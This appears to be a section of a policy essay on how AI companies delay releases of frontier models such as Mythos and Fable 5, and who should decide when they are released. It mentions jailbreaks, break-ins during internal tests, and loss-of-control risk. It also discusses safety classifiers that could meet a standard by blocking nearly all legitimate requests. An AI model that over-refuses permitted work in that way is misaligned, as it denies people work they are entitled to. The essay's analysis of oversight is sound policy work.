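In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have led people to accuse it of hype and of regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit itself). The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay to pre-training, 11 days after a stock-market debut that had raised $81 billion, so the announcement evidently did not scare investors away, whatever caused the rise.

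A warning can be true even if the company issuing it benefits from it. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its model was dangerous, because it benefits from the attention either way, the warning is not evidence of danger. Anyone who thought the danger 30% likely beforehand should still think it 30% likely. It would be a mistake to take the warning on trust, or to treat the company's motive as evidence that the model is harmless. We have to judge the danger from other evidence, such as the tests of Mythos Preview by AISI, which had no product to sell.

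A sincere company's standards can also be too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but considers even the best practice it wants others to copy "woefully inadequate".

Some people suspect that a company might present a shortage of computing power as caution. A developer that can't serve a large model to everyone has a reason to limit access, and it would rather talk about safety than about a lack of chips. Outsiders can't easily test this, because companies don't publish how they divide their computers between training, research and customers. Anthropic could have limited demand for Mythos through its high price, and in June it offered Fable 5 to a huge number of people, which suggests that a shortage doesn't fully explain the Mythos delay. The suspicion fits the pre-training delay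 somewhat better, since postponing a large training run frees computers for other work. A company could also delay for both reasons.

Outsiders can test a company's claims about what a model does if the company gives them access, and they can confirm a published flaw for themselves, but they usually can't see whether a classifier has fallen short of an internal standard. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

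The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could see what such reports leave out. When a release is delayed, they would help most by publishing a dated copy of the original schedule and the test results that led to the change. If a developer refuses to let anyone confirm even those, its explanation for the delay deserves little weight.

### What ends the delay

The main strength of the 90-day rule is that a fixed date puts pressure on everyone. Its weakness is that the date arrives whether or not anyone has repaired anything. For a single flaw, the maker who faces the deadline can also write the patch, but a deadline for a model would fall on thousands of software makers, many of whom never agreed to it.

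Anthropic has preferred to wait for better safeguards, both for models like Mythos Preview and in its November pause on releases. Waiting makes sense when misuse is the danger, but outsiders can't tell when the safeguards are good enough unless the company publishes its standard. The standard could limit both the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of legitimate requests that the classifier blocks, with an outside tester measuring both. Without a limit on blocked legitimate requests, a company could meet its standard by blocking nearly everything.

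Tying release to repairs would best fit the purpose of a head start. But in the autumn, the list of suspected flaws grew about as fast as maintainers patched them, so a promise to wait until they had fixed 90% might have kept the model restricted indefinitely. It would be more practical to track a fixed list of the most serious confirmed flaws and measure how many machines have the patches.

The strongest reason to end a restriction is that attackers can download something comparable. Withholding the model then no longer keeps the ability from them, while defenders on the waiting list still go without it. A sensible rule would set an end date in advance, let the company extend it if it publishes its reasons, and end the restriction early if an open-weight model catches up. Anthropic's delay to pre-training, which has a January target and a possible extension, comes fairly close to the first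 part of this rule, although the company alone decides whether it has made enough progress.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) suggests that part of the restriction could be permanent. Developers would keep attack-trained agents inside closed, audited test networks and use them to train or supervise other agents that only detect, diagnose and repair. They could release these defensive agents to everyone. This might work well for spotting intruders, but it's harder to see how it would work for code, because repairing code and attacking it take many of the same skills, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

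### Who should decide

Just Security considers Project Glasswing a promising start but says it "leaves too much to individual companies' judgment". A company that decides alone weighs its own costs against dangers that mostly fall on other people, and its rivals can undermine a delay by releasing similar models. Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms' ability to run cyber attacks* reports that the US government has had a framework since August 2026 for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, but companies take part voluntarily.

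Several of the more detailed proposals for binding rules come from Anthropic itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. He wants qualified outsiders to test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release.

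Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a policy framework that June. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to hire an independent evaluator to see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish a review.

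Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic therefore suggests that agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and, in high-stakes cases, assign developers one of the top-rated evaluators at random. This would remove much of the problem, though evaluators who hope for future work in such a small industry may still hesitate to offend its largest companies. Public funding, which Anthropic also recommends, would make evaluators less dependent on those companies.

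An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court and have emergency measures expire after a set period unless a judge upheld them. They could also bar the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

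That last limit would protect companies from a hostile administration, a real concern for Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. But if officials learned of a dangerous jailbreak from secret intelligence, as they may have done in June, they could do nothing until an evaluator or the developer confirmed the risk. An emergency order that expires unless a judge sees the evidence seems a better compromise. It would have let the government suspend Fable 5 quickly, but required it to show a judge its evidence to keep the suspension in place.

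In November Amodei called for speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, in addition to tests of individual releases. According to Scripps News, he also wants risk assessments to cover models that a company uses only internally. This would close a gap, given the year's break-ins during companies' own tests.

Rules like these would probably suit Anthropic, which already does much of what they require. The thresholds would exempt small competitors, which weakens the accusation that the company wants to shut them out. But they also leave a gap where restricted releases are most vulnerable, because a small developer could adapt a powerful open-weight model without reaching them. Nor can an American agency stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

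The power to block a release also doesn't determine who should get the model first. Landolt and colleagues criticise the leading AI companies' safety policies for setting thresholds for releasing or withholding a model without addressing timing. A regulator with the same two options could only let both attackers and defenders have the model, or neither. To give defenders a head start, it would also need the power to approve early access for them, decide which small and foreign organisations to include, and set an end date for the restriction.
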